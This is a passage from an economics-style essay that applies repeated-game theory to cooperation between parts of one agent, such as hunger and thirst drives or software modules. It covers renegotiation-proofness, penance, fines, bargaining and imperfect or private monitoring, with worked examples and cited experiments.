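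But because neither part can leave, neither can punish the other by ending the relationship. An employer can fire a dishonest worker and hire someone else. Thirst can't dismiss or replace hunger, so it has to punish hunger by grabbing, and the resulting dithering hurts thirst too. After a breach, both would therefore gain by agreeing to forget it, which may weaken the threat of punishment.

Bonuses can replace dismissal to some extent. MacLeod and Malcomson describe an experiment by Armin Falk, David Huffman and MacLeod in which bonus pay improved performance even though employment protection limited the threat of dismissal. This is encouraging for parts that cannot separate, but the people in the experiment could pay each other money.

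Subjective evaluation is a greater difficulty. Suppose thirst promises to yield whenever hunger's need is greater, but only thirst can tell how strong its own need is. Thirst would have to lose something by claiming great need, or it would make that claim every time. Drives can't end the relationship as firms and workers can, so they could only go through a spell of conflict. In MacLeod's model of employers and workers, such conflict serves the same purpose as separation by destroying enough value to keep reports honest. For the drives, this would mean occasional dithering even if both had always told the truth.

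### Joining several deals together

Parts of one agent usually have more than one thing to settle. Bernheim and Whinston (1990), in *Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior*, identified conditions under which competing in several markets helps firms collude. The same reasoning applies to two drives that have several deals with each other.

Suppose hunger and thirst have one deal about daytime and another about the night. A drive that breaks the daytime deal gains 4 now and loses 10 in every later period, while a drive that breaks the night deal gains 9 now and loses 5 in every later period. At δ = 0.5, the future losses are worth 10 and 5 now. If the two deals are kept separate, the daytime deal holds and the night deal fails.

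If a breach of either deal ends both, a drive that cheats at all might as well cheat on both. It would then gain 13 and lose 15, so both deals hold. Neubauer (1999) describes this as exporting "slack enforcement power" from one market to another.

Linking two deals does not help if both are too weak to hold on their own. If breaking either of two identical deals brought a gain of 12 and a loss of 10, breaking both would bring a gain of 24 and a loss of 20, so the linked deals would also fail. Neubauer notes that linking has no benefit when the firms and the markets are identical. The deals also need to be between the same parts, since hunger cannot use the slack in its deal with thirst to discipline a third drive unless thirst helps punish a breach. If one part can mistake an accident for a breach, linking also puts the safe daytime deal at risk whenever the night deal goes wrong.

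### When a little outside enforcement hurts

Some help from a court can make an informal deal harder to keep, as George Baker, Robert Gibbons and Kevin J. Murphy showed in work published in 1994 and 2002. In their models, a breach ends the informal part of a relationship for good, but the parties can still write the best contract that a court will enforce. The better that contract is, the less they lose by breaking their word.

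In Watson's example, a worker chooses among three projects. The efficient project costs the worker 11 and brings the manager 19, for a joint gain of 8, while each of the others has a joint gain of 6. A court can enforce only bonuses that depend on a noisy signal of the worker's choice, and no such bonus is enough on its own to make the worker choose the efficient project. The worker will choose it only if the manager also promises a reward that no court enforces.

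| Court-enforced bonus | Worker's gain now from another choice | Worst payoff the worker can be held to | Most the worker can lose per later period | Smallest sufficient δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 | 0 | 8 | 9/17 ≈ 0.53 |
| 28 | 3 | 6 | 2 | 3/5 = 0.60 |

The larger bonus reduces the temptation from 9 to 3. But it also guarantees the worker 6 per period after a breach, so the most the worker can lose falls from 8 to 2. The second effect is stronger, so the parties need more patience with the larger bonus.

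This result depends on what the parties can change. Watson, David Miller and Trond Olsen argued in 2020 that outside enforcement always helps if the parties can renegotiate both the court-enforced and the informal parts of their contract. In the example, the contract sets a bonus of 28 for the current period and 4 for all later ones, and each period the parties raise the current bonus back to 28. The worker then has much more to lose later than to gain now. When the two renegotiate every period with equal bargaining power, this arrangement requires a δ of only 1/2, compared with 9/13 for a constant bonus of 4 and 3/4 for a constant bonus of 28.

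Drives may not have this freedom. Suppose a built-in reflex makes hunger and thirst take turns whenever both grab. This stops the dithering and gives each drive 2 per period instead of 1. The drives cannot renegotiate the reflex. It raises their fallback payoff just as an exit worth 2 would, so the δ they need for mutual yielding rises from 1/2 to 2/3. At δ = 0.6, the reflex would end a deal that gave each drive 3 per period and leave each with 2.

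An engineer could avoid this by having the reflex also limit the gain from cheating. If it cut the payoff of a lone grab from 5 to 4, the threshold would return to (4 − 3)/(4 − 2) = 1/2.

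## Impatience, shocks and uncertain value

So far, hunger and thirst have faced the same payoffs in every period, with equal patience and no fixed end to their dealings. Each has also known what the other would lose if cooperation stopped. If any of these conditions changes, a deal that used to hold can fail, even though both drives still see every move.

### A last period that everyone knows

If the drives know they will play exactly four rounds, cooperation unravels backward from the last round, as described earlier, and both grab from the start. This happens even if they do not discount the future.

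Suppose that each round has a 3/4 chance of leading to another. The drives still expect four rounds at the start, but in every round they reach, they expect three more, so a grab always puts future cooperation at risk. Because δ is 3/4, above the threshold of 1/2, they can keep yielding.

Uncertainty about when the interaction will end is not enough to sustain cooperation if there is a known upper limit. If both drives know that the body cannot survive past round 100, cooperation unravels backward from that round, even though the body will probably die much earlier.

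Pedro Dal Bó tested this in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (2005) with 390 students who played prisoner's dilemmas for money. Some played exactly four rounds. Others played until a four-sided die ended the game, which also took four rounds on average. The table gives the percentage who cooperated in each round, leaving out each student's first three games.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
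|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Exactly four rounds** | 35 | 22 | 19 | 11 |
| **Random end** | 46 | 41 | 39 | 35 |

By the last round of the fixed games, cooperation had fallen to about the level of one-round games. But over a third of the students still cooperated at the start, so unravelling was far from complete. One possible explanation is that a player who thinks the partner might be following grim trigger has a reason to cooperate early, even in a fixed game.

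### A surge in temptation

Suppose that in some periods a rich patch of food and water appears, and a lone grab by either drive pays 9 instead of 5. Both drives see the patch before they move. Grabbing now gains 9 − 3 = 6, but the later loss is still 2 per period, so yielding is worthwhile only if 2δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 6. The required δ rises from 1/2 to 3/4, however rare the rich patches are, because a deal to yield in every period must hold even when grabbing pays most.

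At δ = 0.6 that deal fails, but the drives can keep a less demanding one in which both yield in ordinary periods, both grab during surges, and neither treats a grab during a surge as a breach. If a surge occurs at random in one period out of five, each drive averages 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.6. A grab in an ordinary period gains 2 and then loses an average of 1.6 per period, so the deal holds if δ is at least 2/3.6, or about 0.56.

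The drives can do better still if they use a random signal, visible to both, to choose which one grabs alone during a surge. The other drive would gain only 1 by grabbing as well. Each drive now averages 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 4.5 = 3.3, and the required δ falls to about 0.47. Surges then help the deal, because a lone grab worth 9 gives the drives more in total than mutual yielding.

Rotemberg and Saloner (1986), in *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms*, developed this argument for firms that collude without a contract. For example, two firms could share a profit of 10 in a normal year and 30 in a boom, with each year equally likely to be either. A firm that slightly undercuts the agreed price takes the whole market, so it gains an extra 5 in a normal year or 15 in a boom. Price competition then reduces both firms' profits to zero for good. At δ = 4/7, the future profits that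 a cheater would lose are worth at most 10 today. To prevent cheating, the firms therefore have to lower their boom-time price until each earns 10 instead of 15.

This relies on booms being independent of one another. If one boom made another more likely, a firm would also have more future profit to lose during a boom.

The evidence from industry is mixed. Rotemberg and Saloner cited railway price wars in the 1880s and cement prices, which moved against the business cycle. *Business Cycles and Oligopoly Supergames*, a study of manufacturing industries, found little sign of price wars in either booms or recessions. But prices moved against the cycle more in industries with high profit margins, as the model predicts.

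### When one drive is more patient

Hunger and thirst both end when the body dies, but they may still discount the future differently, and a designer can give two software modules different discount factors. Mutual yielding requires each drive's discount factor, δ, to be at least 1/2. If thirst's is 0.4, the deal fails whatever hunger's δ is.

Drives can also gain from being unequally patient. Lehrer and Pauzner (1999), in *Repeated Games with Differential Time Preferences*, showed that two players with different discount factors can both benefit from trading payoffs across time. For example, if thirst has a δ of 0.7 and hunger a δ of 0.95, thirst can grab alone for the first four periods and hunger can grab alone forever after. The average payoff, calculated with each drive's own discount factor, is then 3.80 for thirst and 4.07 for hunger, compared with 3 for each under mutual yielding.

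But from the fifth period on, thirst gets 0 by yielding and 1 by grabbing. It has already had its reward and has no reason to keep the deal. Hunger can foresee this, so it refuses to yield at the start. More patience would not help, because thirst's payoff after the switch is 0 in every period, below its minmax of 1. Lehrer and Pauzner found that many such trades fail however patient the players are, although each player would gain if both kept to the plan.

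A smaller trade can work. Thirst grabs alone for two periods, then hunger grabs alone in two periods out of every three and thirst in the third. Thirst averages 3.10 and hunger 3.08, so both do slightly better than by always yielding. Thirst also keeps the deal, because it always has another turn ahead. Even when it must yield twice before that turn, the rest of the plan is worth about 3.73 to it, versus 3.33 from grabbing forever.

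Dasgupta and Ghosh (2019), in *Repeated Games Without Public Randomization*, explain the general requirement that, at every date, the rest of the plan must give each player at least its minmax payoff. They also show how much this requirement can lower payoffs. If the players could commit themselves, suitable differences in patience would let both get almost their highest stage-game payoff. For the two drives, that would be nearly 5 each.

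People make such trades when later compliance is easy. In *Coordination with Differential Time Preferences*, by Agranov, Kim and Yariv (2024), 204 participants played a game in pairs, and each pair had to agree on one of two outcomes. One outcome paid the first player 6 and the second 1, the other paid the reverse, and failing to agree paid nothing. The two could chat before each game. In one version, the patient player had a 90 percent chance of continuing after each round and the impatient player had a 30 percent chance. The impatient player nearly always got the 6 for the first two or three rounds, and the patient player got it from then on.

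The impatient player had no reason to break this deal, because keeping it still paid 1 and refusing paid 0. The experiment by Agranov and colleagues shows that people can find a trade across time, but it does not test whether they would keep one once doing so left them worse off than breaking it.

### Not knowing what the other would lose

A threat to end cooperation is weak against a partner who would lose little. Halac (2012), in *Relational Contracts and the Value of Relationships*, studied the case where one side doesn't know how much the other would lose. An employer and a worker have a relational contract with bonuses, as in Levin's model, but only the employer knows how good its alternatives are. An employer with poor alternatives would lose a lot if the relationship ended, so it can credibly promise a large bonus. An employer with good alternatives would like to promise the same bonus,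 get the worker's effort and then not pay.

As a simplified example, suppose an employer with poor alternatives would honor a promised bonus of up to 10, while one with good alternatives would honor only up to 4. If the worker thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the alternatives are poor, a promise of 10 is worth 8 on average and motivates the worker more than a safe promise of 4. If the chance is only 30 percent, the promise of 10 is worth 3, and the safe promise works better.

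The employer cannot solve this by choosing a contract that reveals how good its alternatives are. Halac proved that any contract that would identify an employer with poor alternatives would attract one with good alternatives even more, because that employer could also break it. The worker can learn the truth for certain only when one type of employer breaks a promise or rejects an offer that the other type would accept.

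If the employer makes the offers and the worker is moderately confident, the best contract can reveal the truth gradually. Under some conditions, bonuses and effort rise as the employer keeps its promises, but so does the probability of a breach, so the relationship can break down when it is most productive.

If the worker makes the offers, the employer's incentive to mislead reverses, and an employer with poor alternatives wants to seem to have good ones so that the worker will settle for less. When δ is above 1/2, the worker cannot find out whether the employer's alternatives are poor by making a tough offer, because even an employer with poor alternatives would reject it to get better terms later.

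Neither drive can leave the body, but one may do worse than the other when both grab. Suppose thirst does not know whether hunger gets 1 or 2.5 per period from mutual grabbing. At δ = 0.6, hunger would keep a deal to yield in the first case. In the second, its threshold is (5 − 3)/(5 − 2.5) = 0.8, so it would grab at once. Let p be the probability thirst assigns to the first case.

- If thirst yields, it gets 7.5 in total in the first case and 1.5 in the second, or 1.5 + 6p on average.
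- If thirst grabs, it gets 6.5 in the first case and 2.5 in the second, or 2.5 + 4p on average.

Thirst therefore yields only if p is at least 1/2. A signal from hunger that it suffers badly from conflict would not help, because hunger would gain by sending it whether or not it was true.

This problem is greater for lasting differences than for passing ones. Halac points out that if the employer's alternatives vary independently from period to period, their current value doesn't predict what the employer would lose later, and no breach occurs in equilibrium. Likewise, a drive that only has an unusually good day would have as much future cooperation to lose as on any other day.

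### How people and firms behave

Laboratory experiments test the theory most directly, because the experimenter sets both the payoffs and the chance of another round. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2018) pooled data on 2,415 people from 15 papers. By the seventh game, 49 percent of players cooperated in the first round when mutual cooperation was an equilibrium, and 14 percent did so when it was not. The theory predicts the direction of this difference, but about half of the players still defected in the first round when they could have sustained cooperation.

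Doubts about the partner explain part of this. Dal Bó and Fréchette used a stricter test of whether grim trigger does better than always defecting, against a partner who is equally likely to play either. In the game between hunger and thirst, this raises the threshold for δ from 1/2 to 0.6, which is why thirst needed p to be at least 1/2 in the example above. Unlike the usual threshold, the stricter one depends on what a drive gets when it yields alone. If that payoff were −6 instead of 0, the stricter threshold would rise to about 0.82. By the seventh game, first-round cooperation was 56 percent when the game passed this test and 16 percent when it did not. Even so, cooperation was low in some games that passed.

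Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026), in *Facing the Grim Truth*, removed doubt about the partner. Their participants each played 24 games against a computer. They knew that it followed grim trigger and knew the chance of another round, which ranged from 10 to 70 percent. The best plan was to cooperate throughout a game if that chance was above 50 percent and to defect throughout otherwise. Only 2 of 100 students and 1 of 149 online workers followed this plan in all 48 of their decisions. In a later version with longer games, 3 of 101 students made no mistakes.

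Participants cooperated more when the game was more likely to continue. When the chance of another round rose from 10 to 70 percent, first-round cooperation rose from 10 to 76 percent among the students in the main experiment and from 26 to 74 percent among the online workers. But more than half of each group cooperated at least once after their own defection had made the computer defect for good, when cooperating could only lose them money. Many also cooperated for a while and then defected, apparently guessing that the game was about to end. This became more common with experience, although the chance of another round never changed within a game. Players who believe they can guess when a game will end may therefore cause some of the damage that a known last round would.

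Rocco Macchiavello and Ameet Morjaria, in *The Value of Relationships* (2015), studied Kenyan rose exporters who could sell to regular foreign buyers or at auction. When auction prices peaked, an exporter that kept supplying its regular buyer gave up the extra revenue, so the relationship had to be worth at least that much. By this measure, older relationships were worth more. Violence after Kenya's December 2007 election then left some exporters short of workers. They delivered most reliably to buyers they had known for a moderate time, and less reliably to their newest and oldest buyers. The researchers explain this by reputation: a new relationship was not yet worth a costly effort, while an old buyer already trusted the exporter and would learn little from one more delivery.

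The experiments weaken the objection that parts of an agent are too simple for relational contracts. People calculate badly even after the game is explained to them, but they still cooperate more when they expect it to last longer. These studies don't show that hunger responds to future losses, however, because the people in them knew the payoffs and could reason about them. Exporters could also choose which of several buyers to favour, while hunger has to share one body with the agent's other parts.

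Lack of experience may be a more serious obstacle. From the pooled data, Dal Bó and Fréchette estimated that raising the chance of another round from about 10 to 90 percent would increase first-round cooperation by 13 percentage points in a player's first game, but by 61 points in the fifteenth. Those players learned by starting again with new partners, whereas two drives in one body play a single long game.

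An engineer can restart software modules as often as needed, so Dal Bó's comparison could be repeated with them. One set of modules would learn in games with a known last round, and another in games of the same average length that end at a random round. If both sets cooperated equally often, the prospect of future rounds would probably not be the reason.

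## Renegotiation: punishments that both sides would rather cancel

Every deal described so far relies on a punishment for breaking it. Subgame perfection guarantees that neither drive would gain by abandoning the punishment alone, but both might gain by abandoning it together. This leads to an objection:

1. Under grim trigger, one grab leads to mutual grabbing forever, which hurts the drive that kept the deal as well as the one that broke it.
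2. After a breach, each drive would get 3 per period instead of 1 if they started afresh.
3. If they can talk, they will agree to do so.
4. Each drive can foresee this, so the threat was never credible.

If a drive expects forgiveness, grabbing gets it 5 now and 3 in every later period. Keeping the deal gets it only 3 in every period, so it grabs however patient it is, and the deal fails.

Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, note that economists often assume players talk before the game starts and agree on a good equilibrium. Players who can do that can presumably do it again after a breach. If they believe cooperation is possible, they have little reason to give it up just because one of them cheated.

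### Parts in constant contact

The objection is stronger the more often the drives can talk. Suppose that in each period after a breach, the drives talk before they move with probability r, and forgive the breach if they do. A grab still gains 2, but each later loss of 2 now occurs only if the drives have not yet talked. Grim trigger then works only if δ(1 − r) is at least 1/2. At δ = 0.9, r can be at most 4/9, and if r is above 1/2, grim trigger fails however patient the drives are.

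Two firms that review their contract once a year may have a low r. The parts of one agent interact constantly, and none can leave to avoid the others' proposals, so if they can negotiate at all, their r is probably high.

But hunger and thirst may have no way to make proposals. A learned habit of answering a grab with a grab doesn't stop just because both drives would be better off without it. If they can't make proposals, they can't have negotiated the original deal either, so it must have come from learning, evolution or design.

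Talking may also be costly. Blonski and Herbold (2024), in *Partnerships based on Joint Ownership*, allow for such costs in business partnerships and assume that they stay the same or rise as the partners own more assets together. For the drives, a cost of talking would protect short punishments better than long ones. At δ = 0.8, two periods of grabbing are enough to deter a grab, and cancelling them is worth only 3.6 to each drive, while cancelling permanent grabbing is worth 10.

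A plan can also punish a player for proposing to change it. Safronov and Strulovici (2014), in *Explicit Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, study players who make such proposals explicitly. If thirst offers to end a fight early, the plan could reward hunger, at thirst's expense, for refusing. Thirst would then have no reason to make the offer.

### Weak renegotiation-proofness

In game theory, a continuation of a plan is what the plan prescribes after a given history. Farrell and Maskin call a subgame-perfect equilibrium weakly renegotiation-proof if it has no two continuations of which every player strictly prefers the same one. Otherwise, the players could agree to switch from the worse continuation to the better one. Douglas Bernheim and Debraj Ray independently proposed the same condition in 1989 and called it internal consistency.

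Grim trigger fails this test because both drives prefer yielding forever to grabbing forever. A plan to grab in every period passes because it has the same continuation after every history. The test is weak because it only compares the continuations of one agreement with each other, ignoring better agreements that the players could reach. Farrell and Maskin's strong version also rules out an agreement if every player would do better in another weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium than in one of the agreement's continuations. Some games have no equilibrium that passes the strong version.

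### Penance

The standard reply to the objection is to choose a punishment that the punisher enjoys. Suppose that after a breach, the offender yields for one period while the other drive grabs, and then both go back to yielding. If the offender refuses to yield, it owes the same penance in the next period. Three comparisons decide whether this works:

- **Breaking the deal.** A drive that keeps the deal gets 3 now and 3 in the next period. A drive that grabs gets 5 now and 0 in the next period, and 3 per period after that in either case. Keeping the deal is at least as good if 3 + 3δ ≥ 5, so δ must be at least 2/3.
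- **Accepting the penance.** An offender that yields gets 0 now and 3 in the next period. If it grabs instead, it gets 1 now and 0 in the next period, when it does its penance. It accepts if 3δ ≥ 1, so δ must be at least 1/3.
- **Cancelling the penance.** The punisher gets 5 during the penance and would get 3 if it let the offender off, so it refuses to cancel.

The deal therefore survives renegotiation if δ is at least 2/3, compared with 1/2 for grim trigger. Between these values, a single period of penance is too mild to deter a grab.

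A longer penance is harsher, but the offender must still be willing to accept it. With two periods, it accepts if 3δ² ≥ 1, so the threshold falls to about 0.58. A random length lowers the threshold further. At δ = 1/2, the drives can toss a coin after each period of penance to decide whether it ends. The offender then averages exactly 1, as much as it could get by refusing, and the punishment is just enough to deter a grab. Farrell and Maskin report Eric van Damme's 1989 proof that cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma can be weakly renegotiation-proof at every δ at which it can be subgame-perfect.

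The prisoner's dilemma is unusual because a player can be held to its minmax while the punisher does better than before. Farrell and Maskin give an example of a game with no such punishment, a version of stone-paper-scissors in which the winner gets 1, the loser gets 0, and both get 0 if they choose the same move. Two players could take turns winning and average 1/2 each. But whatever mixture of moves a punisher uses, the offender can choose the move that beats the most likely one, and so do at least as well as the punisher. The only weakly renegotiation-proof payoffs are those of the one-shot equilibrium, 1/3 each.

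Farrell and Maskin also gave general conditions under which patient players can find suitable punishments. Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon (2019) found a mistake in the proof and fixed it by making the conditions slightly stricter. The penance above doesn't depend on that proof, because the three comparisons show directly that it works.

Renegotiation can also protect a part from exploitation. In the earlier example, thirst kept hunger's payoff at 0 by threatening to freeze the body. Thirst gets 5 under that arrangement, the highest payoff in the game, so any punishment that makes hunger worse off makes thirst worse off too. Both would agree to cancel the punishment, so hunger could grab without being punished.

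### Would the new agreement be any better?

David Pearce thought that players should look more closely at the agreement they would be switching to. In his *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria* (1987), players do not switch to an agreement if it too would later call for a punishment that they would all prefer to replace with a fresh start.

Suppose the drives remember that somebody grabbed but not who did. They can't assign a penance, so they punish a breach with a period in which both grab. Weak renegotiation-proofness rules this out, because both would rather go back to yielding. On Pearce's view, the punishment can survive, because the deal they would return to depends on the same threat. If they end the punishment early now, they will expect to do so next time, and the deal will be worthless.

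Pearce's argument justifies a punishment only if no milder one would deter a breach. At δ = 0.7, two periods of mutual grabbing are enough, so the argument does not justify grabbing forever. It also does not justify any fight when the drives know who grabbed and can use penance instead, because a penance agreement never requires a punishment that both want to cancel.

Pearce therefore allows an agreement to have continuations that are worse for everyone, and compares its punishments with those that other agreements would need. According to Farrell and Maskin, the players' loss from this condition vanishes as δ approaches 1.

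### Fines instead of fights

Penance is wasteful, because the two drives together get 5 in that period instead of 6. In *Renegotiation-Proof Relational Contracts*, Goldlücke and Kranz (2013) study games in which two players can also pay each other in every period. An offender can then pay a fine while both drives keep yielding, and the drive that receives the fine has no reason to cancel it.

If the offender pays at the start of the next period, a fine of at least 2/δ deters a grab. Suppose that refusing to pay leads to one period of mutual grabbing, after which the other drive demands the fine again. By refusing, the offender loses 2 and only delays the payment, so the offender will pay if the fine is at most 2/(1 − δ). A fine can meet both conditions if δ is at least 1/2. At δ = 0.6, for example, a fine of 4 works.

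Watson credits Levin with showing that an employer and a worker who can make payments never need an inefficient plan at the start of a period, even after a breach. They can sustain the same cooperation without one. But a fine must still be backed by a threat. If the offending drive refuses to pay, the fight that follows hurts both drives, and they would again gain by skipping it and settling the fine later.

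Without a currency, the drives have to rely on something like penance, which amounts to a payment in control of the body.

### Bargaining after every history

None of these approaches describes the negotiation itself. Miller and Watson (2013), in *A Theory of Disagreement in Repeated Games With Bargaining*, do so with a concept they call contractual equilibrium. Each period begins with talks:

- If the players agree, they choose the best joint play they can sustain and use a payment to divide the gain by their bargaining weights, as in Watson's basic model.
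- If they disagree, nobody pays, and for that period they do what their last agreement laid down for this case. They expect to reach an agreement in the next period.

When the two sides disagree, their actions may depend on who broke the deal earlier, but not on who made the failed proposal or what it contained.

A breach now hurts the offender by weakening its position in the next talks. Suppose hunger and thirst can pay each other and have equal bargaining weights. Hunger has grabbed, and under their agreement, hunger yields while thirst grabs if talks fail. Let x be hunger's average payoff after its breach.

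- If talks fail, hunger could grab anyway, get 1, and face the same talks in the next period. The agreement promises hunger just enough later to make yielding equally good. Disagreement is therefore worth as much to hunger as 1 now and x per period from then on.
- If talks succeed, both yield, and their joint payoff for the period is 6 instead of 5. Hunger gets half of the extra 1.
- Hunger's position is therefore worth 1.5 now and x per period from then on, so x is 1.5.

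A grab gains hunger 2 now but reduces its payoff from 3 to 1.5 in every later period. Hunger keeps the deal if δ is at least 2/(2 + 1.5) = 4/7, or about 0.57, and the same holds for thirst.

If failed talks led to mutual grabbing instead, an agreement would raise the joint payoff from 2 to 6. Hunger would get its 1 plus half of the extra 4, which is 3. It would therefore lose nothing by its breach, as in the original objection. A threat works here only if failed talks leave the offender worse off than the other drive.

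Bargaining power also affects how the drives must divide the benefits. If hunger had all the bargaining power, it would keep the whole extra 1 after its own breach and average 2 per period. When each drive normally gets 3, hunger would have only 1 per period to lose, and its threshold would rise to 2/3. Giving hunger 3.5 and thirst 2.5 would bring both thresholds back to 4/7.

In other relationships, bargaining power limits how much the parties can achieve. Miller and Watson (2023), in *An Active-Contracting Perspective on Equilibrium Selection in Relational Contracts*, consider a worker whose effort e costs the worker e² and brings the employer e + e², for a joint gain of e. A worker with a share π of the bargaining power averages πe after working and 0 after shirking. The cost e² can therefore be at most πe × δ/(1 − δ), which limits effort to πδ/(1 − δ). At δ = 1/2, the limit is 1 if the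 worker has all the bargaining power and 1/2 if the two sides share it equally. A worker with no bargaining power makes no effort, because the employer would bargain away any reward. In Levin's analysis, the limit at δ = 1/2 is 1 however the two sides divide the gain.

Watson, Miller and Olsen (2020) rely on the same approach for their result about court-enforced bonuses in *Relational Contracting, Negotiation, and External Enforcement*. In their model, the parties keep cooperating even after a breach, on terms that depend on what has happened.

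### What each definition assumes about bargaining

Weak renegotiation-proofness assumes that the parts will find and accept any continuation of their agreement that is better for both. Watson points out that in such theories talks never fail and bargaining power plays no role. Pearce's condition requires more foresight, because each part must see that cancelling one punishment would undermine the next. Hunger seems unlikely to have that foresight, though a planning module might.

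Contractual equilibrium allows talks to fail, but it assumes that the parts can pay each other and that no part is punished for making an unwelcome proposal. Safronov and Strulovici drop the second assumption, which makes more outcomes possible. Miller and Watson concede that punishing a part for its proposals can sometimes support better results, but they expect a relationship to be more resilient if it is based on a realistic view of each side's bargaining power.

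They call the source of that power a deep open question. In their formal model, a player's bargaining weight is its probability of making the proposal in a given period. An engineer could set this probability for software modules, but it is unclear what would correspond to it for hunger and thirst. The more urgent need might set the terms, but then bargaining power would shift with every meal, whereas it is fixed in the model.

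## What the parts can see of one another

Most of the deals so far required each drive to see exactly what the other had done. Game theorists call this perfect monitoring. Software modules have it if each writes every action to a log that all of them can read.

Under imperfect public monitoring, all players see the same signal, which is only a clue to what they did. The modules that Dulberg and colleagues built all read the same four internal levels. A falling level could mean that another module had kept the body away from food, or that food was far away.

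Under private monitoring, each player sees only its own signal. If the part that governs hunger senses only blood sugar and the part that governs thirst senses only hydration, neither knows what the other has sensed. A related problem arises when a later self misremembers an earlier self's motives.

### Punishing a breach that nobody committed

In 1984 Edward Green and Robert Porter modelled a cartel whose firms see the market price but not one another's output. A low price could mean that a firm secretly sold more than its share, or that demand was weak. Bhaskar and van Damme point out in *Moral Hazard and Private Monitoring* (1997) that all the firms cooperate in this model's equilibrium, yet a bad enough demand shock still triggers a punishment. Every firm can work out that nobody cheated, but they have to punish anyway, because otherwise a firm could cheat and blame weak demand.

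Suppose hunger and thirst share an alarm, such as a stress hormone. It goes off with probability 0.1 if both yield and 0.5 if one grabs. When it goes off, both grab for a while.

- A grab gains 2 now and raises the chance of an alarm by 0.4. To deter it, each alarm must cost a drive at least 2/0.4 = 5 in future payoffs.
- Drives that never break the deal still set off the alarm in one cooperative period out of ten, so each loses at least 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 per period.
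- Each drive therefore averages at most 2.5 instead of 3, however patient it is.

At δ = 0.9, five periods of grabbing after each alarm are enough, and each drive averages about 2.46.

If a lone grab raised the chance of an alarm only to 0.2, the loss from an alarm would have to be 20, and honest drives would lose 2 per period. That would leave them with 1 each, which they can get by always grabbing, so no deal of this kind would work at any δ.

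The drives lose a lot because the alarm does not show which of them grabbed. Cavounidis, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) explain in *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* that players who cannot tell who is to blame have to destroy some of their joint payoff, whereas players who can tell may shift it from the suspect to the other player. If each drive had its own alarm, the suspect could do a period of penance, which wastes much less than mutual grabbing.

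In 1994 Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Eric Maskin proved a folk theorem for public signals. It requires two things of the signals:

- Any deviation by a player must change the probabilities of the signals.
- For any two players, a deviation by one must change those probabilities differently from any deviation by the other.

Players who are patient enough can then get arbitrarily close to any feasible payoffs that are better for everyone than a stage-game equilibrium. The single alarm fails the second requirement because a grab by hunger and a grab by thirst have the same effect on it. Two separate alarms give four possible signals, since each can be on or off, and four are almost always enough for two players with two moves each.

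Players with a poor signal can also make it more informative by sometimes defecting. In an example that Cavounidis and colleagues analyse, the bad signal has probability 0.1 if both players cooperate, 0.2 if one defects and 0.9 if both do, so one player's defection is much easier to notice when the other is defecting too. Players who occasionally defect at random can therefore do slightly better than players who never randomize, even though each defection does some harm.

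### Why neither drive starts the fight

Private signals cause a problem even when they are quite accurate. Suppose each drive misreads the other's move 10 percent of the time, and one drive's errors are independent of the other's. Both plan to play grim trigger, each using its own signal:

1. Both yield in the first period, but hunger gets a signal that thirst grabbed.
2. Hunger expects thirst to follow the plan, so it concludes that the signal was wrong.
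3. Hunger yielded too, so there is a 90 percent chance that thirst got a good signal. Thirst also doesn't know that hunger got a bad one, so it will probably yield again.
4. If hunger now grabs, it will probably start a fight that would not have happened otherwise. Hunger does better by ignoring the signal.
5. Thirst can foresee this. A grab in the first period would go unpunished, so thirst grabs, and the plan fails.

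At δ = 0.9, and ignoring later errors, hunger should keep yielding as long as it thinks thirst has at least a 1/17 chance of yielding. Here the chance is 9/10. A public alarm avoids the problem, because hunger would know that thirst had noticed the same alarm and was about to grab. Closely correlated private signals work in almost the same way.

Bhaskar and van Damme developed this argument for two traders who exchange lychees for mangoes twice. Good fruit sometimes spoils on the way, and neither trader sees what the other received. No matter how rarely fruit spoils, the traders cannot sustain a plan in which both are certain to send good fruit in the first round.

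The traders can sustain some cooperation if each cheats with a certain probability, because bad fruit is then real evidence of cheating. But even when fruit almost never spoils, this plan doesn't come close to full cooperation. Bhaskar and van Damme show that a random event both traders see, such as a coin toss, solves this. They use it to decide when to "forgive and forget", which makes the punishment milder and lets them coordinate it.

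### Making the other player indifferent

Jeffrey Ely and Juuso Välimäki found another solution for the prisoner's dilemma in 2002. Each player responds to its signals so that the other is indifferent between cooperating and defecting in every period. An indifferent player is willing to punish even when it is sure that the other did nothing wrong.

Suppose again that δ is 0.9 and each drive misreads the other's move 10 percent of the time. Both start by yielding and then follow these rules:

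- A drive that has just yielded switches to grabbing with probability 0.171 if it thinks the other grabbed.
- A drive that has just grabbed goes back to yielding with probability 0.085 if it thinks the other yielded.
- Otherwise, a drive repeats its last move.

When thirst is about to yield, hunger can expect an average payoff of 2.75 from then on whether it yields or grabs. Grabbing gains hunger 2 now, but it makes thirst more likely to grab later, by just enough to cancel the gain. When thirst is about to grab, hunger can expect 1.125 whatever it does. Hunger doesn't need to know what thirst has seen, because both moves are always equally good. Each drive averages 2.75, more than they could average with the shared alarm.

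Ely, Hörner and Olszewski (2004), in *Belief-free Equilibria in Repeated Games*, call an equilibrium belief-free if each player's strategy is optimal whatever the others have privately seen. They found that these strategies can support a large set of payoffs but do not give a full folk theorem for most games other than the prisoner's dilemma, even when the signals are almost perfect.

A full folk theorem took much longer to prove. Sugaya (2022), in *Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, proved one for almost all two-player games with private monitoring if each player has enough possible signals. The players do not need to communicate or see a shared random event.

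Players with weak signals can learn much more by judging many periods together. If a bad signal has probability 0.1 after yielding and 0.2 after grabbing, a drive learns little from a single bad signal. Over 100 periods, a partner that always yields produces about 10 bad signals and one that always grabs produces about 20, while chance typically moves these counts by only 3 or 4. But a drive would have to count its signals and postpone its response, which is much harder than remembering a single move.

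### Would indifferent parts keep to the plan?

An indifferent player has no reason either to follow the plan or to deviate from it. In *Instability of Belief-free Equilibria*, Heller (2017) studied a large population whose members meet in pairs and gradually adopt whichever strategy earns the highest payoff. He showed that in the prisoner's dilemma, a few players who experiment with other strategies can lead the whole population from any cooperative belief-free equilibrium to constant defection.

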